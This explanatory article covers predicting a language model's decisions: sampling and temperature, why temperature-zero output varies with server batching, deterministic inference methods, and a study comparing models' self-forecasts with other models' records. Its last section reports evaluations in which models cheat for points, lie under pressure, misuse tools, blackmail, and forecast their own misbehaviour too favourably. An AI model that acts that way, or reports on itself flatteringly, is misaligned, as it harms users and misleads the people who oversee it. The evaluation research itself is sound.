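# Predicting a language model's decisions without running it in full

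## What counts as predicting a model's decision

Predicting a language model's decision means forecasting what the model will choose in some situation before it chooses. A language model is a neural network that continues text. An agent is a language model with software around it that lets it search a database, send an email or make a payment. The choice can be minor, such as which of four exam answers to mark, or it can move money, as when a purchasing agent accepts a price. Developers want such forecasts because they cannot test a model in every setting it will meet after release. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, consider this gap widest for long interactions with tools and several parties. Traders want forecasts so they can anticipate the other side's next move. *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* (Shapira,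 Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) starts with the example of a buyer's bot facing an unknown seller.

The target model is the model, or the agent built on one, whose decision someone wants to forecast. The predictor is the person or system that makes the forecast. The most direct method is full simulation, in which the predictor runs the target model on the same input, lets it do all its reasoning, and sees what it decides. Other methods are used to get the same answer for less money, or to get some answer when the predictor cannot run the target at all.

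### From a prompt to a choice

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here z(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) uses the example of a toy customer-service agent with four candidate tokens, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The example varies the temperature while keeping the scores fixed.

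| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask for clarification | Deny the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

Above temperature zero, the software usually draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. At zero, the formula would divide by zero, so most software instead always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. In principle, greedy decoding always gives the same output for the same input, but small numerical differences between runs on a busy server can change the output.

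The new token joins the text, the model scores the vocabulary again, and the loop repeats. If the target has to answer at once with a single token, a predictor who can run it and see its probabilities needs only one pass through the network to get the probability of each answer. Reasoning models are harder to predict because they write out intermediate working before they answer. The probability of the final decision is then an average over every piece of working the model might have written, each weighted by its own probability. There are too many possibilities to compute that average directly, so the predictor can only sample from them. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible sequences of just twenty tokens.

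A language model often needs its reasoning to reach a good answer. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) reports tests of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, on logical problems of growing size, such as whether a path connects two points in a network. Accuracy fell to chance as the problems grew when reasoning was switched off, but stayed near perfect when it was on. With reasoning on, the number of tokens rose roughly in line with the size of the problem. Leaving out the reasoning to save money may therefore change the decision.

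Predicting a model's yes-or-no decision without running it in full would save a lot of money, because a full run means paying for all of the model's tokens and then discarding nearly all of them. According to *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), reasoning tokens made up a median of 94.7% of the cost of reasoning-enabled runs, and over 99% in several runs of frontier models. The number of tokens varies a good deal between models. In *Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models* (2026), where models wrote logical rules for a set of visual questions, GPT-5 produced about 18,500 tokens per one-shot attempt and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 2,900. When GPT-5 worked on the same dataset as an agent, it also took in about 2.1 million input tokens per attempt, including text it reread from a cache.

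### The text, the decision and the rate

The exact text is the hardest thing to predict and usually the least useful. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times each on 19 office tasks at temperature 1. The closing message matched word for word less than 5% of the time. The sequence of tools the agents called was much more consistent, with an average similarity of 0.87 on a scale where 1 means identical sequences. The arguments passed to those tools, such as a date, recipient or search phrase, scored 0.69. The study is small and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested, so the figures may be different now, but the ordering makes sense because there are many ways to word a reply and only a few tools to choose from.

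How much of an action counts as the decision depends on what the predictor needs to know. Someone who only wants to know whether an agent will send an email needs to predict only the name of the tool it will call. If it matters who receives the email, the decision also includes the recipient, which makes it harder to predict. In Yagubyan's runs, much of the variation in tool arguments was harmless, such as "Alice" in one run and "alice" in the next, and it did not predict whether the task succeeded.

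Even at temperature zero, a model's wording can vary between runs while its decision stays the same. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times on the same questions. On a logical-deduction task, GPT-4o gave ten identical texts for only 36.8% of the questions but ten identical answers for 99.6%. On college mathematics, no question got ten identical texts, and only half got ten identical answers. Comparing answers instead of full texts therefore removes some of the variation, but the answers can still change between runs.

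A rate is a forecast about many cases together. For example, Blandfort and Pawar measure how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back, with one percentage for each subject in a multiple-choice exam. A predictor can get those percentages right without being able to predict what will happen in the next conversation. That may be enough for a developer deciding where to add safeguards, but it is less useful to a seller with one buyer and one offer.

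Some decisions are numbers. Shapira and colleagues treat predicting whether an agent accepts an offer and predicting the size of its next counter-offer as separate tasks, and score them differently. Success rates on such different targets aren't comparable. Predicting 60% of an agent's messages word for word would be extraordinary, while predicting 60% of its yes-or-no answers correctly may be worse than guessing.

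### What the predictor has to work with

The methods a predictor can use depend mostly on what they have access to. Someone may have more than one of the kinds of access in the rows below. For example, someone with the weights may well have the past records too.

| What the predictor holds | What it allows |
|---|---|
| The weights (the model's learned numbers) and the full prompt | Full simulation on the predictor's own machines, stopping a run early, reading the network's internal activity |
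| The full prompt and paid access to the model, without weights | Full simulation on the provider's servers, asking the model to forecast itself |
| Records of the target's past decisions | Guessing the usual decision, fitting a statistical model, training a smaller proxy model to imitate the target |
| A few games or conversations seen from outside | Comparing the target with agents that the predictor already knows |
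| Nothing from the target itself | Assuming that it behaves as other models do |

An agent's decisions depend as much on its prompt as on its model. Shapira and colleagues tested their predictor on student-built agents that ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash or its Lite version. The agents differed in their prompts, their control code and the fixed rules they fell back on, and the predictor had access to none of these. Running the same Gemini model would not have been enough to simulate the agents, because most of the differences between them lay outside the model.

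Access also complicates comparisons between methods. A model that predicts its own behaviour well after reading its past record might do no better than an outsider with the same record. Blandfort and Pawar therefore compare predictors that have the same information: a bare description of the situation, the model's record elsewhere, or the exact test questions. Only an advantage that remains in such a comparison suggests privileged access, meaning information about a model that the model can use but an equally informed outsider cannot.

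### Scoring the forecast

The simplest score is the agreement rate, the share of decisions on which the forecast matches what the target did. It can mislead on its own, because if a target accepts nine offers in ten, a predictor who always guesses "accept" is right 90% of the time without reading the offers. Any method that costs money should beat this base-rate guess.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", removes that advantage by measuring how well the predictor ranks offers. The predictor gives each offer a probability of acceptance. AUC is the share of all possible pairs of one accepted and one refused offer in which the accepted offer got the higher probability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses the same calculation to check whether an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures. Random guessing scores 0.5, and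 so does the base-rate guess, because a tie usually counts as half. The weakness of AUC is that it depends only on the order of the probabilities, so a predictor whose probabilities all lie between 1% and 2% can have a perfect score.

For rates, Blandfort and Pawar use the correlation between predicted and measured percentages across conditions, which is 1 when the two rise and fall exactly together. They score a constant prediction as zero because it doesn't distinguish riskier conditions from safer ones. Like AUC, correlation can be perfect even when the forecasts are far off. For example, forecasts of 10%, 20% and 30% correlate perfectly with true rates of 50%, 60% and 70%. Blandfort and Pawar therefore also report the average size of the error and whether predictions tend to be too high or too low.

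Even a perfect forecast will not reach the top of these scales if the behaviour is noisy. The best score any predictor could get is called the noise ceiling. Measured rates are noisy because they come from a limited number of runs. A true rate of 70%, measured from ten runs, has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, so a predictor who knew the true rate would still often miss the measured one. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the ceiling by simulating this measurement error, and they drop cases where the behaviour is too noisy or too uniform for any ranking to mean much. For single decisions, the ceiling depends on how often the target model's decision changes between runs on the same prompt.

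### A target that chooses A seven times in ten

Suppose a target model, given one fixed input, chooses A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. A predictor who always says A is right 70% of the time. A predictor who runs the full target once, independently, and reports the result uses far more compute but is right only 58% of the time, because the two runs match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58.

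The psychology paper *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* (Saldana, Claidière and colleagues, 2022) uses the same calculation to explain why it is a mistake for people to pick a button 70% of the time because it pays off 70% of the time. Predicting from a single rerun has the same flaw, because it draws the guess from the target's own distribution.

No other strategy beats 70%. A predictor that says A with probability q, without seeing the target's random draw, has an accuracy of 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), or 0.3 + 0.4q, which is highest at q = 1. The best possible accuracy on a random choice between two options is the larger of their probabilities. A predictor could do better only if it knew something about the draw itself, such as the state of the random-number generator.

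Reruns are still useful because the predictor may not know that A is the more likely choice. The predictor can estimate the probability from several runs and then predict the majority choice. In this example, that prediction is right 61.4% of the time with three runs, 63.5% with five, 66.9% with eleven and 69.3% with twenty-five. Accuracy approaches 70% as the number of runs increases but never exceeds it.

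All this assumes that the target's decision is random on each input. A target that chose A in 70% of past cases may not be random. It might choose A whenever the price is under some limit, and 70% of past prices might have been under it. One rerun would then be right 100% of the time, while the base-rate guess would still be right only 70% of the time. To tell these two kinds of target apart, a predictor needs the self-consistency rate, which is how often the target makes the same decision when run again on the same input.

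On questions with a clear answer, strong models are close to the second kind. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports five runs on each of 77 questions from the American law-school admission test. GPT-5 gave the same answer in all five runs on 97.4% of the questions, and a small 7-billion-parameter model did so on 22.1%. The strong models' few mistakes were also the same in every run, so a rerun would have predicted them, which an answer key could not. Responses to open-ended requests are probably less stable. In Yagubyan's study, the similarity of tool sequences fell from 0.89 on well-specified tasks to 0.79 on ambiguous ones.

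Published consistency figures need some care, because researchers define the word differently. *LUMOS* (2026) uses eleven answers to a question and takes the share that the most common one received. Rabanser and colleagues compute (2p − 1)², where p is how often an agent succeeds at a task. Their measure concerns success, not the choice itself, so an agent that fails in five different ways counts as perfectly consistent. Applied to the same 70/30 target, with enough runs to pin down the probabilities, the definitions give very different numbers:

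| Definition of consistency | Value for a 70/30 target |
|---|---|
| Share of runs with the most common answer (*LUMOS*) | 0.70 |
| Chance that two runs agree (the self-consistency rate) | 0.58 |
| Chance that five runs all agree (*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*) | 0.17 |
| (2p − 1)², with A counted as success (Rabanser and colleagues) | 0.16 |
| Chance that ten runs all agree (Atil and colleagues) | 0.03 |

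### Predictors in decision theory

Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophy in 1969, assumes a skilled predictor. A person may take an opaque box alone or together with a clear box that holds $1,000. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if she forecast that the person would leave the clear one. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) make her right 99% of the time but don't specify her method, which might be a mental model, notes on paper or a computer simulation. Related problems, including one about a seller who profits from forecasting a buyer, also assume the predictor's skill. When the chooser is a language model, researchers can measure that skill, and the arithmetic above limits it. If the model picks its less common option in more than 1% of runs, nobody can forecast its choice between the boxes 99% of the time without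 knowing its random draws.

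## Exact replay at temperature zero

With greedy decoding, a predictor who has the same model and the same prompt should in principle reproduce the target's output token for token and read off the decision. On most servers, exact replay fails for long texts. Whether the decision is still the same depends on how close the choice was and how much the model wrote before making it.

### One prompt, a thousand runs

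The best-known test is in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He and colleagues at the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab. They sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, at temperature zero with reasoning mode off. The replies, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 different texts. The most common one appeared 78 times, so even the best single prediction would have matched only 7.8% of the replies.

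All 1,000 texts matched for the first 102 tokens. They first split at token 103, in the sentence about Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of New York City. Those eight texts account for at most eight of the 80 versions, so the other 992 must have split later into at least 72.

The team then changed the kernels, the low-level routines that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on a graphics processor (GPU). The new kernels were batch-invariant, meaning that they gave each request the same numerical result whatever else the server was processing. With these kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical.

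### How other people's requests change the text

The problem starts with rounding. Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision, often in a 16-bit format called bfloat16 that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. Adding a small number to a large one can lose the small one entirely, so the total depends on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab added eight numbers that should sum to zero (1, 0.01, 0.00001, 0.0000000001 and their negatives) in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

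The order of addition can change which token the model picks. As a toy example, suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Token A's score is the sum of one contribution of 10.0 and seven of 0.04, while token B's score is 10.1. A GPU can give the whole sum to one of its many small processors, called cores, or divide it between two.

| | One core adds all eight | Two cores add four each |
|---|---|---|
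| First four numbers | 10.0, because each 0.04 rounds away | 10.0, because each 0.04 rounds away |
| Last four numbers | Each 0.04 rounds away again | 0.16 on the second core |
| Score of token A | 10.0 | 10.16, which rounds to 10.2 |
| Token with the higher score | B | A |

The exact sum is 10.28, so neither method gives the correct result. Both are legitimate ways to compute the same score, but they lead to different tokens.

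Servers process requests in batches to make better use of the hardware, and the batch size determines which method the kernel uses. With a large batch, there are enough sums to keep every core busy, so each core can add its own from start to finish. With a small batch, some cores would otherwise be idle, so the kernel divides each sum among several cores and then combines the partial totals. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment, which the user can't see or control.

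In a real model, the token depends on many additions. Small differences arise in matrix multiplication, normalization and attention (the step that combines information from earlier tokens), and pass through the layers to the final scores. A server may process a long prompt in one piece or in several, and this choice also affects the order of the additions in attention. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) points out that in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their sub-networks, other requests can affect which sub-networks a token goes through.

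These differences are usually too small to matter. But when the two most likely tokens are almost tied, the differences can reverse their order, and greedy decoding then picks the other token. The model then computes everything after that token from a different context.

In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, and then repeated them on a server receiving six requests a second. The two outputs for a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, and some matched for all 512. After the first difference, most pairs differed again almost at once, partly because an extra word in one text puts the words after it out of line with the other text.

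### Why parallel execution doesn't explain it

Some GPU programs add numbers in an unpredictable order, because many cores run in parallel and each adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes. According to Thinking Machines Lab, a language model normally uses no such operation when it generates text, because programmers have found ways to avoid it with almost no loss of speed. The order in which cores finish therefore doesn't normally explain why output varies at temperature zero, though it is often given as the reason.

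The lab ran two small tests to distinguish between the explanations. Multiplying the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result each time, even though thousands of operations ran in parallel. But multiplying a single row on its own gave a different result from multiplying it as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. The two results differed by as much as 1,669, in sums of 4,096 products of up to a million each. Repeating either calculation gave the same answer.

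The server is therefore deterministic in the narrow sense that the same complete set of requests, handled in the same way, produces the same outputs. But each user sends only one of those requests, so the results look random to them. The lab expects the same problem on servers that use ordinary processors or Google's TPU chips, not just GPUs.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, found the same pattern in small models. They ran each text alone twice, the second time as a control, and then in a batch. Only the batched runs changed any tokens. Batches of 16, 32 and 64 gave identical statistics, which suggests that the software was switching among a few fixed orders of addition.

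Some combinations of text length and batch size happen not to change the results. With texts of 512 tokens, one of the models tested gave the same results at every batch size tried. With 384 tokens, a batch of 32 changed nothing, but batches of 8 and 16 changed the gap between the two highest scores at about 54% of steps. Someone who tested replay only at 512 tokens could wrongly conclude that it always works.

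### How close the two tokens have to be

The size of the numerical shifts depends heavily on the number format. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured them on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, by comparing runs of each text alone and in a batch of 32.

| Number format | Smallest shift in the gap between the top two scores | Changed tokens in 32,640 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 0.000001 | 0 |
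| 16-bit (float16) | 0.0078 | 45 (0.14%) |
| 16-bit (bfloat16) | 0.0625 | 320 (0.98%) |

In a separate float16 run, all 62 changed tokens came from the 4.3% of steps where the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart. *MarginGate* (2026) reports similar rates of change in five larger models, from 0.3% to 1.3% of steps.

The effect on probabilities is also uneven. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters on four kinds of accelerator chip. They repeated each exam question 50 times alongside other questions and compared the token probabilities up to the first point where the texts differed. About 90% of the probabilities they tracked varied by less than 0.01%, and roughly 1% varied by as much as 5%. The large variations were in probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8, while those near 0 and 1 showed almost no variation.

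The softmax formula explains this. With two candidate tokens, a small shift d in the gap between their scores changes the probability p of the first token by about p(1 − p)d. A shift of 0.0625, the smallest step in the bfloat16 test, moves a probability of 50% by about 1.6 percentage points and a probability of 99% by only 0.06 points. Fu and colleagues therefore suggest that one run might be enough to estimate how fragile an output is, since the probabilities show which tokens are uncertain. This would save a predictor many reruns, provided the service reveals the probabilities.

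The studies disagree about the effect of batch size. Fu and colleagues found larger variations as the batch grew from 2 to 16, but Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that the typical shift was almost the same at batch sizes of 2 and 64, possibly because they used texts of a fixed length, which would limit the number of different calculation orders.

### From changed words to a changed decision

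Even a low error rate per token adds up over a long text. If each token changes with probability f, independently of the others, then the chance of at least one change in n tokens is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. At the lowest and highest rates in *MarginGate*, this gives:

| Length of the text | 0.3% of tokens change | 1.3% of tokens change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| 20 tokens | 6% | 23% |
| 100 tokens | 26% | 73% |
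| 1,000 tokens | 95% | Over 99.9% |

The formula is simplistic but fits at least one set of measurements well. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared answers to 256 school-level mathematics problems, each about 119 tokens long, and counted 197 changed tokens, or 0.77 per answer. Independent changes at that rate would affect 54% of the answers, and they found differences in 53.8%.

A model that answers immediately with one token is therefore much easier to replay than one that reasons at length. Where a token changed in those mathematics answers, the median gap between the top two scores was 0.125, which would mean probabilities of about 53% and 47% if there were only two options. The largest gap was 0.5, or about 62% and 38%.

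The target that chooses A seven times in ten at temperature 1 can't be predicted with more than 70% accuracy, because its draws are random. At temperature zero, if the choice is a single token, the model picks A every time unless rounding errors close the 0.85 gap between the two scores. That would be unusual, although a specially trained version of the small model did change one token at a gap of 0.875. Temperature zero can therefore make an uncertain decision almost perfectly predictable without making the model more confident about it.

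Reasoning removes much of this advantage, because one changed token near the start can lead to different reasoning, which may end in a different decision. If a share D of reruns have different reasoning, and two runs with different reasoning reach the same decision with probability s, then the decision changes in about D(1 − s) of reruns. Suppose 95% of long texts differ. If the model still nearly always reaches the same decision, with s = 0.99, only about 1% of decisions change. If s = 0.58, as for two independent draws from the 70/30 target, about 40% change.

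There is less published evidence on decisions than on tokens. Atil and colleagues are among the few who have counted changed answers at temperature zero. *M-GATE* (2026), which tests models on grammar and translation, cites their work for the finding that rerunning a model at fixed settings can change its accuracy by a few percentage points, especially for reasoning models. The share of answers that change must be at least as large as the change in accuracy, and could be much larger, because answers that go from right to wrong offset those that go from wrong to right.

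Tests at higher temperatures give a rough comparison. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2025) asked models each multiple-choice question ten times and counted a question as consistent if at least nine answers matched. The models had to give the letter of their answer immediately.

| Model | Consistent at temperature 0.3 | Consistent at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
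| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 98% | 94% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 8 billion parameters | 79% | 50% |
| Llama 3 base model, 8 billion parameters | 53% | 11% |

All of these runs used random sampling, which changes the output much more than rounding does. If a large model keeps the same answer on 94% of questions at temperature 1, rounding alone should change very few of its immediate answers at temperature zero. This is weak evidence about a model that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers.

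A difference of a few tokens can lead an agent to take a very different action. In an example from Hydari and Iqbal, a small change in a database query determines whether it selects only active records or pending ones too. Agents also read outside data, so a rerun can go differently because a price or web page has changed, even if the model behaves identically.

### What a second party can reproduce

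Replay doesn't strictly require temperature zero. The random draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, a formula that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. Many servers use the seed to generate a noise value g(i) for every token i and then pick the token with the highest value of

z(i) + T·g(i)

where z(i) is the token's score and T is the temperature. At zero the noise disappears and the rule becomes greedy decoding. At any other temperature, a predictor with the seed can compute the same noise, so the limit of 70% on the 70/30 target no longer applies. Near-ties still cause trouble, because a small shift in the scores can change which token comes first after the noise is added.

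Karvonen and colleagues tested how closely a second party can follow a provider in this way. They generated about a million tokens per setup at temperature 1 with three open-weight models of 8 to 30 billion parameters, and varied the software, the type of GPU and the number of GPUs sharing the work. With the same seed, over 98% of tokens matched. Where tokens differed, there were usually only two or three plausible alternatives.

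This figure overstates how well a fresh rerun would do. The second party fed the provider's finished text into the model and checked each token given the provider's preceding text, so a mismatch didn't affect later checks. In a fresh rerun, the first mismatch changes the text that every later token depends on. If each token had exactly a 98% chance of matching, independently of the others, a 100-token text would match completely only 13% of the time. The method also checks only text that a provider has already produced, so it can't forecast what a model will do.

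*EigenAI* (2026) describes a system that makes replay more reliable by fixing the seed, the software and the order of calculations. Its developers processed 1,000 prompts on two separate machines, both with Nvidia H100 GPUs. Across 10,000 runs, the tokens and the scores behind them matched exactly. When they compared the H100 with the older A100, the scores differed by about one part in ten million. This was the developers' own test, but it suggests that exact replay on another machine is possible if the hardware is of the same type.

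Customers of a hosted model have much less control. Citing OpenAI documentation from 2023, Hydari and Iqbal note that some commercial services accept a seed but promise only best-effort reproducibility, because the provider may change its systems. Some reasoning models don't accept temperature zero, according to *M-GATE*. The same model can also behave differently at another provider. Karvonen and colleagues cite an evaluation by Moonshot AI, which developed Kimi K2, in which some providers' versions were only 61–72% similar to a reference version in their use of tools. Differences of that size could easily affect an agent's decisions.

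### The price of determinism

Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they can't change the order of additions to suit the workload. Thinking Machines Lab measured the slowdown on Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model than the one in the Feynman test, and said it had not put much effort into optimization. Developers of SGLang, a popular program for running language models, later adopted the approach (LMSYS, *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, 2025). Gond and colleagues compared SGLang's deterministic mode with their own method on Llama-3.1-8B.

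| Method | Result | Same workload without determinism |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab, first version | 55 seconds for 1,000 short texts | 26 seconds |
| Thinking Machines Lab, faster attention kernel | 42 seconds for 1,000 short texts | 26 seconds |
| SGLang's deterministic mode, one request in eleven needing it | 415 tokens per second | 931 tokens per second |
| LLM-42, one request in eleven needing it | 911 tokens per second | 931 tokens per second |

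SGLang does badly in this comparison because one request that needs determinism slows down all eleven. When the server had thousands of requests to process, its deterministic mode generated 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty suggest 32-bit arithmetic as another option because it changed no tokens in their test, but they estimate that it roughly doubles memory use and computation.

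LLM-42 generates tokens at normal speed and checks them afterwards. Suppose the server has produced three tokens for a request. It runs them through the same model again in a check that always handles the same number of tokens, so the additions always happen in the same order. If only the first token matches the check's result, the server keeps that one, takes the second from the check, discards the third and continues from there. The check takes little time because a model can process many existing tokens at once but has to generate new ones one at a time.

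The server repeats more work when it checks tokens in larger groups. When Gond and colleagues checked one request at a time, they regenerated 6.8% of tokens with groups of 32 and 46.4% with groups of 256. Checking small groups from several requests together kept the repeated work below 11% in all their main tests, even when every request needed determinism. *MarginGate* checks only tokens with a close runner-up, which roughly halved the delay that LLM-42 adds in two models.

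Training can also reduce the number of close calls. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty fine-tuned a model with the usual training loss plus a penalty:

λ · max(0, m − gap)

Here the gap is the difference between the top two scores, m is the target gap and λ sets the penalty's strength. They set m to twice a score shift that was almost never exceeded in their measurements, because the top score could fall by that shift while the second rose by just as much. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the penalty reduced the share of mathematics answers with any changed token from 53.8% to 38.1%, but it also reduced accuracy from 35.9% to 33.1%.

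The training made changes rarer, but those that remained occurred at the same typical gap as before. Training on mathematics gave no benefit on programming tasks. The trained models had at most about half a billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a large model.

None of these methods helps a predictor much unless the target's operator uses it too. A predictor with batch-invariant kernels will get the same text from every rerun on their own machine, but a target running on an ordinary busy server may produce different text. Agreement among the predictor's reruns therefore doesn't show how reliable the forecast is.

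### What a replayer must hold

Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can control everything that exact replay requires. A customer of a hosted service usually controls only the prompt and some of the settings. For a guaranteed replay, the predictor needs:

- **The weights**, in the same version and the same number format. A compressed copy of the model computes different scores.
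- **The full prompt**, including hidden instructions, tool descriptions, earlier messages and any documents that the software added.
- **The decoding settings and the seed.** These include the temperature and any rule that excludes unlikely tokens. Above temperature zero, the predictor also needs the same random-number generator at the same point in its sequence.
- **The software**, down to the version of the kernels and of the program that turns text into tokens.
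- **The hardware**, meaning the same type of chip and the same division of work when several chips share the model.
- **The batch conditions**, or a system on both sides that makes them irrelevant. Without such a system, the predictor would have to recreate the batch sizes that the target's server used at every step.
- **The outside inputs**, if the target is an agent. These are the results that its tools will return, along with anything else it reads during the run, such as the time or a user's reply.

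## Records of past behaviour against the model's own forecast

A predictor who lacks the weights, the prompt or the budget for a full run can use records of what models did in earlier tests, or ask the target model what it would do. Blandfort and Pawar compared these approaches by predicting rates of behaviour, such as how often a model gives in to an insistent user. Other models' records worked much better than the target's forecast of itself, except where behaviour differed strongly between models.

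### How the comparison worked

The study covers nine models from six companies. Three of them (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) ran both with and without reasoning and count as two entries each, so there are twelve entries in total. The nine tests measure exam accuracy, giving in to pushback, cheating for points, discrimination, lying under pressure, misuse of tools, breaking company rules, handing customers over to human staff, and harmful acts such as blackmail.

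The pushback test uses 20 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The model answers a question, and a scripted user then insists that a different option is correct. For each subject, the researchers measure the share of correct answers that the model abandons. If a model answers 16 law questions correctly and then abandons four of those answers, its rate for law is 25%. Each subject is one condition, and the predictor has to forecast the model's rate for it. The researchers used 34 subjects to choose the best settings for each prediction method, then froze the settings and scored the forecasts once on the other 23.

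When asked directly, Meta's Llama 3.3 predicted a rate of 0% for every subject. After seeing the exact questions, it made forecasts that correlated at 0.20 with the measured rates. The other models' average rate in each subject correlated at 0.37, and computing it required no queries to Llama.

The fifteen methods differ in what the predictor sees and whose behaviour the question is about. The main ones scored as follows, averaged over models and tests:

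| Method | Information used | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Other models' average behaviour | Their measured rates on the same conditions | 0.53 |
| Average of other models' forecasts of themselves | The exact test questions | 0.35 |
| Outside analyst (Claude Sonnet 4) | The target's rates on other conditions | 0.28 |
| Target's forecast for AI agents in general | The exact test questions | 0.28 |
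| Target's forecast of itself | The exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Target's forecast of itself | Its own rates on other conditions | 0.19 |
| Target's forecast for AI agents in general | A description of the situation | 0.16 |
| Running the target on invented scenarios | A description of the situation | 0.14 |
| Target's forecast of itself | A description of the situation | 0.04 |

A correlation of 0.53 accounts for about 28% of the variation between conditions, and one of 0.24 accounts for about 6%. The other models' average differed from the measured rate by a mean of 18 percentage points, compared with 23 points for the target's forecast with the exact questions.

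The other models' average has a big advantage over the target's own record because it uses measurements from the test conditions, but somebody must have run those models first. Blandfort and Pawar therefore use the average to separate shared behaviour from model-specific behaviour, rather than as a standard that self-prediction must meet. The average is still a practical predictor when results for other models already exist, since it needs no new calls to any model.

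The other models' average reached a median of 69% of the noise ceiling (the best score that the noisy measurements allow), while the target model's own forecast, made with the exact questions, reached 27%.

Fifteen of the 108 combinations of model and test were excluded because no ranking of conditions was reliable enough to score. In nine of them, the model never showed the behaviour. GPT-5.5, for example, took the harmful action in none of its 480 runs of the blackmail test at either reasoning setting. A base-rate guess would have been right every time, so the averages leave out some of the easiest behaviour to predict.

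### A forecast about AI assistants in general

If a model had privileged access to its own tendencies, its forecasts of itself should fit its own behaviour better than they fit other models' behaviour. When the models were given the exact questions, their forecasts fit their own behaviour only slightly better, with a correlation of 0.27 compared with 0.25 for the behaviour of other models. Replacing "you" with "capable AI agents in general" did not make the forecasts less accurate.

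In a smaller check on the tuning data, Blandfort and Pawar asked six models to forecast each other's exam results, with each model identified by name. The other five models' forecasts for Llama 3.3 correlated with its actual results at 0.29 to 0.50, while Llama's own forecast correlated at 0.07.

The target models had no special advantage in predicting themselves from past records either. Claude Sonnet 4 predicted the targets from their records better than they predicted themselves, but it might be better at interpreting such data. The researchers therefore had each of the six smaller models read every model's record, including its own. The average correlation was 0.24 when a model read its own record and 0.25 when it read another's.

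Larger models didn't clearly do better. On the four tests that allowed the comparison, the frontier models' direct self-reports beat those of the smaller models by 0.02, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement is still possible. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learn from their training text what AI assistants are generally like, and that training doesn't reward them for keeping track of their own habits.

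Asking the target adds a little information beyond the other models' average. With that average controlled for, the target's forecasts with exact questions still had a correlation of 0.12 with behaviour, mostly because of the discrimination and pushback tests. But combining the two methods worked only about as well as using the better one alone.

When the predictor has the exact questions, asking the target for its own forecast takes one call per question, up to twenty per condition. The exam-accuracy test has only twenty questions per subject, so the predictor could give the target the exam with about as many calls and get the real answers.

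Running the target on invented scenarios took the most computation, with 50 conversations of up to five user turns for each condition, plus a second model to write the scenarios and a third to grade the results. It did poorly on most tests but scored highest of the methods on the blackmail test, at 0.56. Giving the scenario writer the exact test material reduced that score to 0.27. The resulting scenarios copied the format, an inbox full of emails, but rarely recreated the pressure that led models to misbehave.

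### The flattering bias

The models' forecasts of their own behaviour were also too favourable. Forecasts made from a description alone were 19 percentage points below the measured rates on average, and 42 points below on the tool-misuse test. Some of this is a general tendency to guess low. To isolate the effect of asking a model about itself, Blandfort and Pawar compared each forecast with the same model's forecast for AI agents in general. On the six tests where a high rate is harmful, the forecasts about the model itself were 15 points lower, or 9 points lower when the model was given the exact questions. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they were 7 points higher.

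More explicit wording could make the bias worse. On the cheating test, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite forecast an average cheating rate of 75% from the ordinary description. When the prompt explicitly described the behaviour as picking a wrong answer for more points, its forecast fell to zero.

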